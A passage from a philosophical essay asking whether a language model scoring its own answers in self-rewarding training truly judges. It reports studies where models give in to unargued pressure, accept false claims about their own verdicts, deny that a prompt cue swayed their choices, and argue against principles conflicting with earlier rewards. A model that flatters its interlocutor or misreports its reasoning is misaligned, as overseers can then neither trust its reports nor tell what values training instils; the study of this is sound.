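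If this is right, the argument about rationales is unnecessary, because even a judge whose written reasoning was perfect would only simulate judgment, whatever experiments on its scores showed. But the argument for this view concerns moral responsibility, which may require more than judging does. A young child can judge that one tower is taller than another without being morally responsible for much.

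The appeal to statistics is also weaker than it looks. Sekatskaya replies that critics of this kind confuse the training objective with the mechanism that achieves it. Training rewards predicting text, and an internal model of what the text describes may be the best way to do that. Keshet accepts that meaningful thoughts could be physical processes, so describing a system in terms of probabilities can't by itself show that it lacks them. The argument therefore has to rely more on the claim that models lack any connection between words and things. Goldstein and Levinstein dispute that claim in defending mental representation in language models, though they concede that the data on whether models have stable dispositions to act are not decisive. It is also less obvious what contact with the physical world would add to verdicts on mathematics or code.

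Other arguments from principle have less force against judges. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) would, if correct, show that a model can't assert its verdict, but a person can judge without asserting anything. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that a next-word predictor's choices are bound to be intransitive, so it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ideal rationality is too high a standard for judgment, since people judge without meeting it. A loop that ranks answers by their average scores also can't produce such a cycle, because numbers have a fixed order.

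At the other extreme, responding to reasons might be enough for judgment. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) treats the ability to change behaviour in response to new information or reasons as a critical part of moral responsibility, and ascribes it to language models. On this kind of view, the silent judge exercises judgment, and so, apparently, does a reward model that outputs a single number. Many readers will find this standard too weak, because a spelling checker responds to misspellings, which are reasons to correct a text, without judging anything.

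A defender can answer that a spelling checker responds to one kind of fault, while a capable judge responds to many kinds and to how they matter for different requests. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that receptivity to reasons follow an understandable pattern supports this answer. Judgment then becomes a matter of degree, which seems acceptable. But responding to more kinds of fault doesn't give the model ownership. Sekatskaya herself credits current reasoning models only with weak reasons-responsiveness and "emergent" agency, and reserves genuine agency for future systems with continuity over time and a stable personality.

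### Answering for a verdict

Someone could accept that a model judge responds to quality and still deny that its verdict is a judgment, because a person who judges is answerable for the result, as Mara is for her mark. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies a similar standard from the philosopher Robert Brandom to a language model. By that standard, anyone who gives a reason takes on a commitment, and must repair or withdraw it when it conflicts with something else they have said.

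In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested something close to this by adapting the choice-blindness experiments to judges. Fifteen language models compared pairs of answers and gave reasons. The experimenter then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, called response A "unhelpful and repetitive", but after being told it had chosen A, it praised A for addressing the request directly.

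Most of the models thus defended the verdict they had given, but they could simply read that verdict and their reasons in the earlier text. When Wu had the models give only a label at first, four of the fifteen accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that some models match their reply to the earlier text without real self-monitoring. That may be true of those four, but six others hardly ever accepted the false statement in either condition, and a system with no memory outside the text can monitor its past choices only by reading that text.

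In a matching study, 50 people compared answers online and missed 91% of the secret swaps. They had a harder task than the models because they saw only the swapped answer when they explained their choice, so the result doesn't show that models know their choices better than people do.

Pressure had a much greater effect. Wu correctly stated the model's choice, then said, without giving an argument, that the other answer was much better and suggested reconsidering. The thirteen models that received this version correctly gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. An objection is some reason to reconsider, and the answers were often close in quality, but giving in nine times out of ten suggests that these models had little commitment to their verdicts. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may give in less often.

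A better test of answerability would include both valid and invalid objections. A judge that answers for its verdict should withdraw it when someone points out a real error in the preferred answer, and keep it when the alleged error is invented. The test would distinguish such a judge from one that gives in to every objection or to none.

A model can answer for a verdict without knowing what caused it. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), models made moral choices with a cue in the prompt that favored one option. Sometimes their choices shifted significantly away from the cue. When asked afterwards, the models identified the cue but denied that it had any effect in 78% of these cases. In one reply, the model insisted that it had simply chosen to save three people instead of two. Many individual denials could be true, because a shift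 across many trials doesn't show which choices the cue changed. Even if a denial is false, the model can still answer for its choice, because saving more lives is a good reason for it whatever led to the decision.

Some philosophers think that models could meet a demanding version of the standard. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI system is accountable if its commitments to the relevant norms are strong enough, and proposes conditions that experiments could check. Even if the model is capable of such commitments, the self-rewarding loop does not use that capacity. Nobody challenges the scores before the program turns them into training pairs, so a verdict that the model would have withdrawn if questioned still affects the next version.

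### Taking part in shaping its own values

Developers sometimes describe self-judging as a way for a model to improve itself, which easily leads to the claim that the model helps to shape its own values. This is true in the causal sense that the model's scores select the pairs, and the pairs change its later behaviour. But that is a weak sense, because a judge that scored answers by length or by coin toss would also change its successor.

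The claim that the verdicts are the model's own judgment is more interesting if the changes they produce in training follow reasons, which requires the verdicts to respond to what makes answers better. A judge that gives no written reasons meets this condition as well as one that does, because the model is trained only on the ranking. Whether the stated reasons determine the scores matters more to the people supervising training. They can tell from those reasons what values the model is acquiring only if the reasons determine the scores or accurately report what does.

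Even a responsive judge may only be applying someone else's values to its own answers. If the prompt awards points for comprehensive answers in the voice of an AI assistant, the model's verdicts help make it more like the assistant the prompt's writers had in mind. To take part in choosing its values, the model would have to respond to reasons for and against the criteria themselves.

Disobeying a criterion wouldn't be enough to show that a judge's verdicts are its own judgment. The models Howe and Carroll trained argued against whichever written principles conflicted with their earlier rewards. It would be better evidence if a judge questioned a criterion for a good reason and stopped when that reason no longer applied. For example, a judge might award the point for comprehensiveness but add that the rubric encourages padding. In the basic self-rewarding loop, that remark wouldn't change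 the criteria.
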